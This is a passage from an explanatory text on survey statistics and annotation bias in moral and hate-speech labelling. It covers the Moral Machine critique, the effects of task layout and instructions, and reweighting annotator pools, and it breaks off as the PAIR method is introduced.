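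To derive the formula, let *R* be 1 for people who take part and 0 for everyone else, *G* be a person's answer, and *f* be the share *n*/*N* who take part. The sample average is the population average of *R* × *G* divided by the population average of *R*, which is *f*. Subtracting the population average of *G* leaves the covariance of *R* and *G* divided by *f*. This covariance is the correlation of *R* and *G* multiplied by their standard deviations, and the standard deviation of *R* is √(*f*(1 − *f*)). Dividing that by *f* gives √((1 − *f*)/*f*), which is another form of the formula's middle term. The derivation requires no assumptions about how people came to take part, so the formula applies to a website's respondents as well as to a random sample.

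Meng's main example is the 2016 US presidential election. He supposes that all the polls together reached 1% of the 231.6 million eligible voters, about 2.3 million people. Let half of the electorate support Donald Trump, and let the correlation between supporting him and responding be −0.005. Meng obtained a correlation of about this size by comparing a large online survey, the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, with the actual vote. The error is then

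−0.005 × √99 × 0.5 ≈ −0.025

and the polls put Trump's support at 47.5% instead of 50%. A random sample of *m* people has a standard error of 0.5/√*m* on this question, which equals 0.025 when *m* is 400. By this measure, 2.3 million self-selected respondents are worth about 400 randomly chosen ones. An analyst who mistook them for a random sample would report a margin of error below 0.07 percentage points, when the real error is 2.5 points. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

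A correlation of 0.005 is large for this purpose. In the election example, it means that 0.95% of Trump's supporters responded, compared with 1.05% of everyone else. In a random sample of the same electorate, the correlation would typically be around 0.00007. In the earlier example of the mother and her son's messages, 1,000 labels from a skewed pool gave 70% when the population's figure was 55%. If that population had 100 million adults, an even smaller correlation, about 0.001, would account for the whole 15-point error.

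Nobody knows the correlation for the Moral Machine, because it depends on the answers of people who never visited the site. Meng points out that a sample contains no direct information about it, since everyone in the sample took part. But we can calculate the error for an assumed value. The country with the most participants had 448,125. If it has 250 million adults who divide evenly on some question, and the correlation is again 0.005, the error would be about 6 percentage points. The estimate from all 448,125 participants would then be about as accurate as one from 72 people chosen at random.

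How much self-selection matters depends on how lopsided the answers are. For simplicity, we can assume that each person always favors either the younger or the older group. If the public were evenly divided, people who favor the young would have to be almost three times as likely to visit the site as people who favor the old to produce the observed split of 74.5% to 25.5%. That seems unlikely. To produce the 53% to 47% split in favor of staying on course, people who favor staying on course would have to be only 13% more likely to visit. Self-selection alone could therefore have produced the weakest preferences, while the strong ones probably describe how most people would answer these particular dilemmas. The tiny standard errors don't reflect this difference because they measure only sampling error.

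The paradox has occurred in vaccination surveys. According to *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023), two surveys overestimated the share of Indian adults who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine in mid-2021. The survey with a typical sample of 25,000 was further from the official figure than the one with a typical sample of 2,700.

Weighting can reduce the correlation, but Meng doubts that it could bring it down to a random sample's level when researchers don't know how likely each person was to take part. His formula also covers only the error that comes from who answers, and it applies when the recorded answers mean what they appear to mean. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a response to later work that used the formula, objects that the formula leaves out other sources of survey error. One of those sources was very large in the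 Moral Machine.

### What happened when people could choose equal treatment

In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving proposed forbidding cars from choosing between victims by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues noted that this clashed with their respondents' strong preference for sparing the young. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that the clash came largely from how the question was asked. Respondents who agreed with the German rule could not say so on the Moral Machine, because every available answer killed one group to save the other.

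To test this, Bigman and Gray recruited about 3,000 people through Prolific, an online research platform, using quotas meant to match the US and UK populations by age, gender and ethnicity. The participants were still volunteers, and older people were somewhat underrepresented, particularly in the US. Excluding 647 people who failed attention checks left 1,174 American and 1,178 British participants. Bigman and Gray asked them directly how manufacturers should program driverless cars, with a separate question for each attribute except species.

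Bigman and Gray randomly assigned participants to one of two versions. In the forced-choice version, participants chose, for example, whether the car would kill elderly people to save children or kill children to save elderly people. The other version added a third option, to treat the lives of the two groups equally.

The forced-choice answers followed the same pattern as the Moral Machine's. When participants had to choose between men and women, 87.7% chose to save women. When they could choose equal treatment, 97.9% did, so at most 2.1% still wanted the car to favor women. About 80% chose equal treatment for children and elderly people, and it was the most common answer on every attribute except the number of lives.

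Bigman and Gray describe their forced-choice results as closely matching the Moral Machine's, but the match is better in the direction of the preferences than in their size. In their study, 87.7% chose to spare women and 12.3% chose to spare men, which corresponds to an AMCE of about 0.75. On the Moral Machine, the preference for sparing women was one of the weak ones, well below the 0.49 for age. The difference is probably because Moral Machine visitors had other factors to consider. A visitor who slightly favors women may still spare a group of men because the women are crossing illegally. Bigman and Gray's participants had only gender to consider, so even a slight preference could decide their answer.

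This also explains how people can sincerely give both answers. Somebody may believe that a car should ignore gender and still pick women when a questionnaire requires a choice. The forced choice then records how they would break a tie. Bigman and Gray illustrate the problem with race, which the Moral Machine did not include. If people had to choose between killing Black and white pedestrians, their combined choices might reveal a racial bias, but it would not follow that they want racist cars.

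Participants may have liked the equal-treatment option because it was the only one that did not mention killing. In a second study, with 843 American participants from Mechanical Turk, Bigman and Gray reworded it to say that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question. Most participants still chose this option for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). The main exception was obeying the law, where 53.1% wanted the car to spare people crossing legally over those crossing illegally.

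A third study asked 993 Mechanical Turk workers to choose which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One car used only features of the situation, such as the number of lives and whether it had to swerve. The other also used people's age, gender and status. Of the participants, 89.9% chose the first car. This choice between whole policies is closer to the decision a regulator faces than choosing who should die in a particular crash.

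### The reply from the Moral Machine's authors

In a reply published alongside the critique, Awad and colleagues accepted that how a question is asked can affect the result but argued that Bigman and Gray's method had its own bias. They noted that the original equal-treatment option left out the word "kill" and suggested that it could just as accurately say the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". They expected fewer people to choose this version. As evidence, they noted that the milder rewording in the second study had already reduced support for equal treatment by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

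Part of that drop may come from a change in respondents, because the first study used quota-matched volunteers from two countries and the second used American Mechanical Turk workers. Only an experiment that randomly assigned people from the same group to the two wordings could separate the effect of the wording from that of the sample. Even after the drop, large majorities favored ignoring gender, fitness and status. But the drop does show that 97.9% should not be taken as a precise measure of how many people want equal treatment.

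Awad and colleagues also argued that Moral Machine visitors could have expressed a belief in equality through their choices. A visitor who thought age should not matter could have decided every dilemma on other grounds, and if millions had done so, they wrote, the preference for the young would have disappeared. But if 51% of the 2.3 million participants, more than a million people, had ignored age and the rest had always spared the young, the AMCE would still have been 0.49. The preference disappears only if nearly everyone ignores age, or if those who favor the young and those who favor the old cancel out.

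Awad and colleagues' strongest evidence came from data they had not used in the original paper. After finishing the dilemmas, visitors could adjust nine sliders to show how much each attribute should matter. The age slider, for instance, ran from a baby to an elderly person, and its midpoint meant treating the two equally. They had slider positions from 585,531 users. On four of the sliders, the most common position favored one side, with users preferring humans over pets, more lives over fewer, the young over the old, and people crossing legally over jaywalkers. For gender, fitness, swerving, and passengers versus pedestrians, the most common position was the midpoint.

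Users' slider answers clearly differed from their dilemma choices on only one attribute, social status. In the dilemmas, they tended to spare high-status characters such as executives over homeless people, but on the slider they most often chose equality. Awad and colleagues suggest that the dilemmas may have revealed an implicit bias that users would not want a car to act on.

The sliders allowed people to choose equality without any mention of killing, but each slider started at an estimate of the user's preference based on the 13 choices they had just made, so anyone who left it alone repeated the forced-choice result. More than 99% of users moved at least one slider, and Awad and colleagues found the same pattern when they looked separately at the users who had moved each one. But a person who drags a slider from a suggested position may stop short of where they would have put it on a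 blank scale. The users were also a subset of the same self-selected visitors, those who had agreed to answer further questions.

The two sides ended up agreeing more than their headline results suggest. On gender, fitness and status, both found that equal treatment was the most common answer when respondents could choose it. Both also found considerable support for favoring people who obey the law, at least in Bigman and Gray's second study. They disagree mainly about age, where most of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted equal treatment and the most common slider position favored the young. The two sides used different questions and different respondents, and either difference could explain the disagreement. It would be clearer to first ask respondents whether a car should consider age at all, and then ask those who say yes whom it should favor.

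The Moral Machine's answer options changed its results more than its sample did. Reweighting the American respondents to match the census hardly altered the strongest preferences, and forced-choice preferences in Bigman and Gray's quota-matched samples went in the same direction. Adding an option to ignore gender reduced the share who wanted the car to save women over men from 87.7% to no more than 2.1%. Participants got their version at random, and the gap is too large to have come from chance differences between the two groups. The comparison of samples is less rigorous, since nobody gave the original dilemmas to a probability sample, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection. But even if every adult in the United States had answered the forced-choice question, making *n* equal to *N* and the error in Meng's formula zero, the result would not show how many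 wanted the car to ignore gender.

### From many preferences to one rule

A car can't act on a distribution of opinions. It needs a rule that picks one outcome. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2018), a team that included some of the Moral Machine's creators, proposed a way to derive one in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, using the choices of about 1.3 million Moral Machine participants. Their method gives each possible outcome a score by multiplying each of its features by a coefficient and adding up the results:

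score = β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + …

The *x*s are features of the outcome, such as how many children survive, and the βs are their weights. Noothigattu and colleagues estimate each participant's βs from their choices, then average them across participants and use the averages to score the outcomes in new dilemmas. The car takes whichever of two outcomes has the higher score.

Averaging coefficients can give a different result from a vote on each dilemma. Suppose three people each give an adult's survival one point. Two of them also give a child's survival one point, but the third gives it five. The average for a child is about 2.3 points, so the rule saves one child over two adults, although two of the three people would save the adults. Someone with extreme coefficients therefore has more influence than someone with moderate ones. Because the method estimates coefficients from forced choices, large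 ones may show only that a person answered consistently, not that they hold strong convictions that could justify the extra influence.

The rule also turns a slight preference into an absolute one. If the averaged coefficient for women is slightly higher than the one for men, the car will save the women every time the two groups are otherwise identical. Almost all of Bigman and Gray's participants rejected this policy when they had the option. The Moral Machine dilemmas used to train such a rule do not directly measure that objection.

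*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) examines how averaging people's preferences affects minorities. It considers a population of two groups, where everyone within a group has the same preferences, and measures how often the averaged rule sides with the minority when the groups disagree. The paper proves that the rule sides with the minority in a smaller share of these disagreements than the minority's share of the population, even if everyone answers honestly. The shortfall grows as the groups' preferences move further apart.

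A geometric picture shows why. Think of each group's coefficients as an arrow, with both arrows the same length and an angle θ between them. If the dilemmas vary evenly in all directions, the groups disagree on a fraction θ/180° of them. The averaged arrow lies between the two, closer to the majority's. The minority wins the disputes on which the averaged arrow and the majority's arrow give different answers. If φ is the angle between those two arrows, the minority wins a fraction φ/θ of all disputes, where

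tan φ = α sin θ / (1 − α + α cos θ)

and α is the minority's share of the population. For a minority of 30%, the formula gives the following results.

| Angle between the groups | Dilemmas on which they disagree | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 29.6% |
| 90° | 50% | 25.8% |
| 120° | 67% | 21.1% |
| 150° | 83% | 12.5% |

When the groups nearly agree, they have few disputes, and the minority wins almost its proportional share of them. When they disagree about most things, the minority wins few disputes, and it wins none if the groups' preferences are exactly opposed. A majority vote on each dilemma would be worse for the minority, because the larger group would win every dispute, however much or little the groups disagreed overall.

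Respondents may also answer dishonestly. A group that understands the method can exaggerate its preferences to pull the average towards itself, and the other group can do the same. Feffer and colleagues showed that this contest does not always reach a stable outcome, in which neither group gains by changing its answers, but that when it does, the majority wins every dispute. One alternative they discuss is a random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences. A 30% minority would then win 30% of disputes on average, but a car's decision about whom to save would depend on a lottery.

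A skewed pool makes the minority's position worse. In the earlier example, group B was half of the population but only a fifth of the annotator pool. If its preferences were at a right angle to group A's, averaging over the whole population would decide half of the disputes in group B's favor, compared with about 16% when averaging over the pool.

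## How the wording and layout of a task change the labels

The Moral Machine's forced choice was unusually restrictive. Most annotation tasks restrict people less, but their designers still decide how to word the question, which buttons appear together on a screen and which question comes first. These decisions also change the labels, even when the items and the source of annotators stay the same.

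### Five layouts for the same tweets

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Annotation Sensitivity* with 3,000 English-language tweets. They recruited 917 US annotators through Prolific and randomly assigned each to one of five versions of a task. In every version, annotators judged whether a tweet contained offensive language and whether it contained hate speech, and a tweet could contain both. All annotators read the same tutorial, which included definitions and examples, and only the arrangement of the questions differed. Each tweet received three labels per version.

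| Version | Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both categories and "neither" on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| B | Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| C | Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| D | All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| E | All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

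A researcher who used version D would report a quarter more hate speech from the same tweets than one who used version A. Kern and colleagues suspect version A is the most common layout, because it takes the fewest clicks. It also produced the lowest share of both labels, perhaps because annotators who could tick several boxes stopped after one, or because seeing the two categories side by side made them dwell on the difference and pick only one. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The hate speech button also always came first, and Kern and colleagues write that they should have included a version with the buttons reversed.

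Question order mattered most in versions D and E, where annotators went through all their tweets twice. Each label was more common when its question came first, perhaps because annotators grew bored by the second pass and flagged less. Order made little difference in B and C, where the two questions alternated tweet by tweet. Kern and colleagues report that the drop in hate speech labels from 29.6% to 28.2% is statistically significant (*t* = 5.93). But the published percentages give a *t* of only about 2 even if every label counts as independent, and labels from the same person usually resemble each other, so this effect is tentative. Kern and colleagues also cite a larger effect from a 2022 experiment by Beck and colleagues, in which annotators found hate speech in 46.6% of tweets when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second.

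The items an annotator has just seen may also affect their labels. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), an annotator who scored texts for subjectivity reported giving lower scores after seeing several highly subjective texts in a row. Each annotator saw the texts in a different random order, which stops the effect from always affecting the same texts but also makes annotators' scores differ for reasons unrelated to their opinions.

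Kern and colleagues then trained BERT, an older language model, on each version's labels for 2,250 of the tweets, tested it on the other 750, and averaged the results over ten training runs. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages a model's success on tweets with and without the label, so that guessing scores 50%. On test labels from all five versions combined, the models' scores for offensive language ranged from 77.2% (trained on version A) to 80.2% (version C). For hate speech they ranged from 68.1% (version C) to 70.4% (version B). Models did not do better on labels from their own version than on labels from the others. The version that supplied the test labels also affected the scores, so a developer who changed the layout could wrongly conclude that the model had become better or worse.

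### How far this bears on moral labels

These annotators judged offensiveness, using definitions they were given, and someone can find a joke offensive without thinking that the person who told it did wrong. The seven-point shifts therefore can't be assumed to apply to moral labels. Similar effects are likely, though, because annotators can get bored or tick boxes hastily whatever the topic. Kern and colleagues also cite survey research which found that opinion questions are more sensitive to wording and order than factual questions.

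Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, studied something closer to blame, the judgment that a rule has been broken. They invented four codes, covering office or school clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and comments on a forum. For each code, two groups of Mechanical Turk workers labelled 2,000 images or short texts, with 20 workers from each group labelling each item. One group saw the rule and judged whether the item violated it. The other group did not see the rule and reported only whether each of three features was present, such as "high skin exposure". The researchers counted a violation if a worker reported any of the three.

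Workers who judged the rule directly found fewer violations than the factual group. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. Part of the gap could arise because three questions give three chances to say yes. If 5% of workers mistakenly reported each feature, independently of the others, about 14% (1 − 0.95³) would report at least one and so produce a violation. But workers who knew the rule were also less likely to report 11 of the 12 features. Telling the factual group what the judgment was about, for instance that the clothes were for an office or school, did not remove the difference.

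A developer might likewise ask annotators whether the mother read private messages and whether her son had agreed, rather than whether she did wrong, and then use a formula to decide from the answers whether to label her action "wrong". If people treat moral rules as they treated these codes, the formula would produce that label more often than the annotators would. Balagopalan and colleagues' models trained on the factual labels similarly predicted more violations than people found.

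### Asking for a view or for a rule

Instructions can also determine whose judgment a label records. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive instructions, which ask for the annotator's own view ("Do you think the mother did wrong?"), from prescriptive instructions, which ask the annotator to apply somebody else's rule ("Does her conduct breach these guidelines?").

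Suppose the guidelines allow parents to read a child's messages if they suspect drug use. Ten annotators who disagree about whether the mother acted wrongly could all correctly answer that she had not breached the guidelines, and their agreement would reflect the guidelines. If two answered differently, the developer would learn that those two had misread the guidelines or that the guidelines were unclear. Neither result would show how many people disapprove of what she did, because only descriptive instructions can yield a distribution of moral views.

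Röttger and colleagues demonstrated the difference by randomly assigning 60 UK workers from Mechanical Turk to three groups of 20. Every worker labelled the same 200 tweets, on which earlier annotators had split two to one.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' κ |
|---|---|---|
| Give your own opinion of whether the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply detailed guidelines on hate speech | 93.7% | 0.78 |
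| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' κ (kappa) is a measure of agreement that corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Pairs of annotators in the own-opinion group agreed on an average of 73.9% of tweets. The published figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 67.4% agreement, because one of the two answers was much more common than the other. So κ is (0.739 − 0.674)/(1 − 0.674), or 0.20.

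Because annotators were assigned at random, the group with detailed guidelines is unlikely to have consisted of people who already thought alike. The detailed guidelines kept annotators' opinions out of the labels, but the short definition did not. Annotators given the short definition agreed with one another no more than those asked for their own opinions, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which tweets their members disagreed about. Röttger and colleagues infer that people with little guidance fall back on their own views.

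Labels collected in this way are hard to interpret because they mix the annotator's opinion with an attempt to follow a rule. Röttger and colleagues put the original labels of one Twitter corpus in this category. Both they and Kern and colleagues drew their tweets from that corpus, and Kern and colleagues' own annotators also worked from brief definitions and a few examples. Among the moral datasets, Social Chemistry 101 is closer to the prescriptive kind, because its workers recorded the judgment expressed in a rule, not their own.

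Even with descriptive instructions, how much annotators disagree depends on the task. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) had 104 people rate, on a five-point scale, how harmful ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender were. Before labelling, 60 of them discussed related personal experiences with a chatbot and received a written summary to keep beside them. These annotators rated 17.3% of posts "clearly harmful", compared with 9.5% in the control group. Their ratings were also more spread out, with an average entropy of 2.05 bits, compared with 1.88 in the control group. Entropy is 0 when everyone gives the same rating and 2.32 bits when the five ratings are equally common.

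Munir and colleagues treat the wider spread of ratings as evidence that annotators were not simply guessing that the researchers wanted higher ratings. This is not strong evidence, because the ratings would also spread out if only some annotators made that guess. The experiment was also small, and the researchers had designed the posts to divide people with different backgrounds. Still, the result suggests that a pool of annotators has no fixed level of disagreement for a developer to measure. Quick reactions and considered answers can both be sincere, and a developer has to decide which to collect.

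### Separating conviction from inconsistency

Descriptive instructions also leave errors and wavering in the data. Robert Chew, Stephanie Eckman, Christoph Kern and Frauke Kreuter offer a way to separate these from opinion in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*. They start from the standard model of measurement, in which an observed answer equals a true value plus an error:

*Y* = μ + ε

If a task has one right answer per item, every annotator is trying to report the same μ. For contested tasks, Chew and colleagues let each annotator have a true value of their own:

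μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ

Here μⱼ is the shared reading of item *j*, and δᵢⱼ is annotator *i*'s stable deviation from it. The label that the annotator gives on a particular occasion *t* depends on this personal value and on three further influences. In the case of the mother and her son's messages, the full list might look like this:

- **Shared reading (μⱼ):** people generally lean towards disapproving of what she did.
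- **Stable deviation (δᵢⱼ):** one annotator lost a brother to drugs and always takes her side.
- **Item difficulty (βⱼ):** the account leaves out the son's age, which makes the case hard for anyone to judge.
- **General tendency (ρᵢ):** one annotator is quick to choose "wrong" on every item.
- **Situational noise (σᵢⱼₜ):** one annotator is tired and clicks without reading to the end.

A developer who wants a distribution of moral views needs to capture the reading of an item that annotators share and the stable ways individuals differ from it. But a single "not wrong" could come from an annotator who lost a brother or from one who was tired. If both label the item again a week later, the bereaved annotator will probably give the same answer, while the tired one may not.

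For yes-or-no labels, the separation takes only a little arithmetic. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that annotator *i* answers "wrong" on any one occasion, and let *p* be the average of these probabilities. Then

*p*(1 − *p*) = average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) + variance of *p*ᵢ

The left side is the total variance of single labels. On the right, the average measures people's inconsistency and the variance measures stable differences between them. A seven-to-three split has a total variance of 0.21. All of it is stable difference if the ten annotators hold firm views, and all of it is inconsistency if each one wavers, answering "wrong" 70% of the time.

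A second round of labels from the same annotators distinguishes the two cases. One person's two answers differ with probability 2*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ), so half the share of people who change their answer estimates the inconsistency. None of the ten firm annotators would change their answer, while about 42% of the waverers would.

The kidney allocation study by Boerstler and colleagues contains a moral case with almost this split. In one scenario, 72% of responses favored one patient and 28% the other, for a total variance of 0.202. Participants kept to their usual choice 87.9% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 14.5 percentage points between participants. From these figures, the inconsistency is

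0.879 − (0.879² + 0.145²) ≈ 0.085

or a little over 40% of the total. Most of the variance came from people who reliably disagreed with each other. But inconsistency still made up a large part of it, even though people repeated their usual choice almost nine times in ten.

Repeating a question measures consistency only if people don't remember their first answer, so the kidney study shuffled the order of the patients and their features. Participants changed their answers more often on comparisons that they found difficult and spent longer on, which suggests real indecision. They may also have changed their minds between rounds, and researchers can't distinguish this from noise with only two rounds of labels.

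### One shared truth or many

Chew and colleagues tested their framework on VariErr NLI, a dataset about language. Its four annotators read 500 pairs of statements and decided whether the second statement in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. They also explained each answer. Two months later, they judged whether each label and its explanation, including their own, made sense.

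The results depended on the definition of an error. When Chew and colleagues counted any departure from the consensus label as an error, error rates varied more across items (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's log-odds scale) than across annotators (0.30). The odds of an error were nine times higher on ambiguous items, but this partly follows from the definition of ambiguity, since an item counted as ambiguous if the annotators had accepted more than one label for it. When they counted only cases where annotators later rejected their own label, error rates varied greatly across annotators (1.19) and hardly at all across items (0.05). The odds of this kind of error were about a third lower on ambiguous items, as people tended to stand by their answers even where others had answered differently.

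The framework also includes a test of whether a task has one shared truth or many individual ones. It models the chance that an annotator, acting as judge, accepts an annotator's label, and divides the variation among four sources. If there is one truth and some items are confusing, most of the variation should come from the items. If people have their own stable readings, most of it should come from the annotators and particular pairs who consistently accept or reject each other's labels.

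| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| How readily the judge accepts labels | 1.16 |
| The item | 0.94 |
| The particular pair of labeller and judge | 0.23 |
| The labeller | 0.02 |

Chew and colleagues conclude that the task is closer to having many individual truths, but the figures support this only in part. Items account for four times as much variance as pairs of judge and annotator, and who supplied the label made almost no difference. Judges account for the most variance, but this could be because some people are more lenient about explanations, not because they read the statements differently. In four of the sixteen pairs, annotators judged their own labels, which may have increased the variance between pairs. Four people are also too few to estimate how much annotators in general differ. Chew and colleagues describe the diagnostic as evidence for individual readings but not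 proof, since two annotators may agree because they use the same shortcut.

The dataset can't test what the framework implies about situational noise, because nobody labelled an item twice. The two "trials" per label in the analysis are two ways of scoring the same answer, one of which takes the explanation into account. The kidney study is better evidence because its participants answered the same questions more than once.

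The balance between items and annotators may differ for moral labels. To find out whether people share a moral view, researchers using the diagnostic would also need to ask whether they agree with a label, as well as whether it makes sense. Someone who thinks the mother did wrong may still accept that "not wrong" makes sense, given another annotator's reason for it.

### Consistent answers that depend on the design

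Repeated labels collected with the same wording reveal noise but not framing effects. The framework has no separate term for the design of the task, and Chew and colleagues leave such effects to future work. When every annotator sees the same version, its average effect becomes part of what looks like the shared reading, so even perfectly consistent answers can depend on the design.

Language models also label consistently when the task design is fixed, but less so when it changes. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven models each label the 3,000 tweets from Kern and colleagues' experiment three times under each of 12 task designs. The designs varied in whether the model answered the two questions together or separately, saw one tweet or six at a time, and had to state its confidence. With model and design fixed, the three runs agreed closely, with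 a median κ of 0.91. When only the design changed, the median fell to 0.76. Across all combinations of model and design, the share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%.

Reiter and colleagues compared this sensitivity with that of the human annotators by measuring the standard deviation of the share across designs. They left out the model designs that asked for confidence because no human version had asked for it.

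| | Human annotators, five versions | Language models, six designs |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 3.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Hate speech | 2.7 points | 5.1 points |

The comparison is rough because the human and model designs differed. Each human version also had different annotators, so some of the human variation comes from the people and not the layout. That would make the human figures too high, and the models' sensitivity would then exceed the humans' by more than the table shows.

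Humans and models also reacted to the same change in opposite ways. Presenting both questions together lowered the share of tweets that people labelled offensive by about 6 points. Asking models both questions together, with the offensive-language question first, raised the share by 2.7 points. A developer therefore can't use a language model to predict how a new layout will affect human annotators, or the reverse.

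Reiter and colleagues advise researchers to compare at least two defensible designs on the same items before trusting a percentage. Kern and colleagues suggest using several designs during data collection, so that one layout doesn't affect all the labels. Combining the results is reasonable when the designs differ only in details such as the order of the screens, but less so when the questions themselves differ. For example, averaging the Moral Machine's forced choices with answers to a question that allowed equal treatment would not produce a result for either question.

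## Reweighting an existing pool with PAIR and jury learning

Changing the wording or layout of a task does not change who performs it. A developer who has bought labels from a skewed pool can recruit new annotators or adjust the labels already collected. Adjusting them is cheaper, and survey researchers have long done it. Machine-learning researchers have borrowed their methods and added some of their own.

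### Weighting the labels

Post-stratification gives every annotator in a group the same weight:

weight = group's share of the target population / group's share of the pool

Groups A and B disagree about the mother reading her son's messages. Each group makes up half of the population, but A supplies 80% of the pool and B supplies 20%. An annotator from group A therefore gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and one from group B gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. With 100 labels, the weights change the count as follows.

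| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| "Wrong" labels | 64 | 6 | 70 |
| Labels after weighting | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| "Wrong" labels after weighting | 40 | 15 | 55 |

The estimate moves from 70% to 55%, which is the population's figure. It also becomes less precise, because 20 people now supply half of the result. Sarig, Galili and Eilat (2023), in *balance*, a paper on Meta's software for weighting surveys, give the usual measure of this loss, the effective sample size proposed by the statistician Leslie Kish:

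effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For these labels, the effective sample size is 100²/(80 × 0.625² + 20 × 2.5²), or 64, so the weighted labels are about as informative as 64 equally weighted ones. The standard error is about 6.2 percentage points, compared with 5.0 for a random sample of 100. This increase is small compared with the 15-point bias that the weighting removes.

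Kish's formula uses only the weights, so it gives the same figure for every item in a dataset. But it assumes that the weights are unrelated to the answers, and here group B has both the larger weight and the lower share of "wrong" labels. Calculating each group's sampling error separately gives a standard error of 5.6 points, equivalent to about 79 random labels. The formula overstates the error here because weighting fixes each group's share of the result, which would vary by chance in a random sample.

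Real adjustments involve more than two groups. Post-stratification divides people into cells, one for each combination of traits. Two sexes, five age bands, four levels of education and four ethnic groups make 160 cells, which is more than the 137 workers who annotated Social Chemistry 101. Developers can't weight a cell with nobody in it, and if a cell has only one person, that person may get a very large weight. Developers can cap the largest weights, which makes the estimate steadier but leaves some of the bias in place.

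Raking is an alternative that needs only the population's total for each trait. It adjusts the weights until the sexes have the right shares, then adjusts them again for age. The age adjustment slightly upsets the balance of the sexes, so the cycle is repeated until all the totals are close to their targets. Raking avoids the problem of tiny cells, but it doesn't guarantee the right share for each combination of traits. A raked pool can have the correct weighted shares of women and of people over 60 and still give too little weight to women over 60.

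Reweighting is also difficult when each item has few labels. If ten annotators from the example's pool label each item, some items will have nobody from group B, and about 27% will have exactly one person. If the weights were calculated item by item, that one person's label would make up half of the result. It is safer to calculate the weights for the whole pool and use them for averages over many items, but the distribution for any single item remains unreliable.

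### When the weights give the wrong answer

The 55% is correct only because group B's recruited members answer like the rest of group B. Suppose 30% of the recruited members still say "wrong", but only 20% of group B at large would. The population's figure is then 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20%, or 50%. Weighting still gives 55%, because the weights and labels have not changed.

Within each group, whether people take part must be unrelated to how they would answer. Sarig and colleagues call this condition the missing-at-random assumption. It fails in the example because members of group B who would say "wrong" were about 70% more likely to join the pool than those who would not. The labels don't show this difference, so the same uncertainty remained after the Moral Machine's researchers weighted their American respondents to match the census.

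The *Literary Digest*, an American magazine, ran into this problem in 1936 when it predicted that Franklin Roosevelt would lose the presidential election. About 2.4 million of the 10 million people it contacted replied. Its mailing lists leaned towards richer households, but Sarig and colleagues cite research suggesting that most of the error arose because people who strongly disliked Roosevelt were keener to reply. Weighting by income would have corrected this error only if people with the same income had been equally likely to reply, whatever they thought of him.

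Weighting can still improve an estimate when its assumption fails. With the true figure at 50%, the weighted estimate is too high by 5 points and the unweighted one by 20. But weighting can also make an estimate worse, because it gives extra weight to the answers of whoever represents a small group. If 80% of group B at large would say "wrong", as in group A, the population's figure is 80%. The unweighted 70% is then 10 points off and the weighted 55% is 25 points off. In this example, weighting improves the estimate only if fewer than 45% of group B at large would say "wrong".

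Sarig and colleagues add a second condition, positivity, which requires that every kind of person in the target population had some chance of taking part. They point out that no weighting will make a survey of people in the United States represent Canadians. Likewise, a pool recruited through an English-language website can't represent people who read no English, even if its ages and incomes match theirs.

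For weighting to reduce bias, the traits it uses must also be related to the answers. If groups A and B both said "wrong" 70% of the time, weighting would leave the estimate at 70% and only make it less precise. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) cites a simulation of Korean election polls by Jang and colleagues, in which weighting by region, sex and age barely reduced the bias. How much it helped depended on how well those traits explained people's votes. A developer therefore can't assume that the traits in a census are the ones that explain people's answers to a moral question.

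Finally, the weights need to match the right population. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) surveyed people who use AI assistants, who tend to be younger and more educated than other adults. Weighting this sample to match all adults would have added bias by making it resemble people who don't use assistants, so the survey used estimates of the AI-using population instead. A developer collecting moral labels would likewise need to weight annotators to match either the product's users or the general public, depending on whose views the labels are meant to represent.

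### PAIR: copying the labels of under-represented annotators

The calculations so far produce a percentage, but a developer usually wants to train a model, and a correction to the labels may not carry over to the model. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*. Their method, Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR), applies weights by copying instances.

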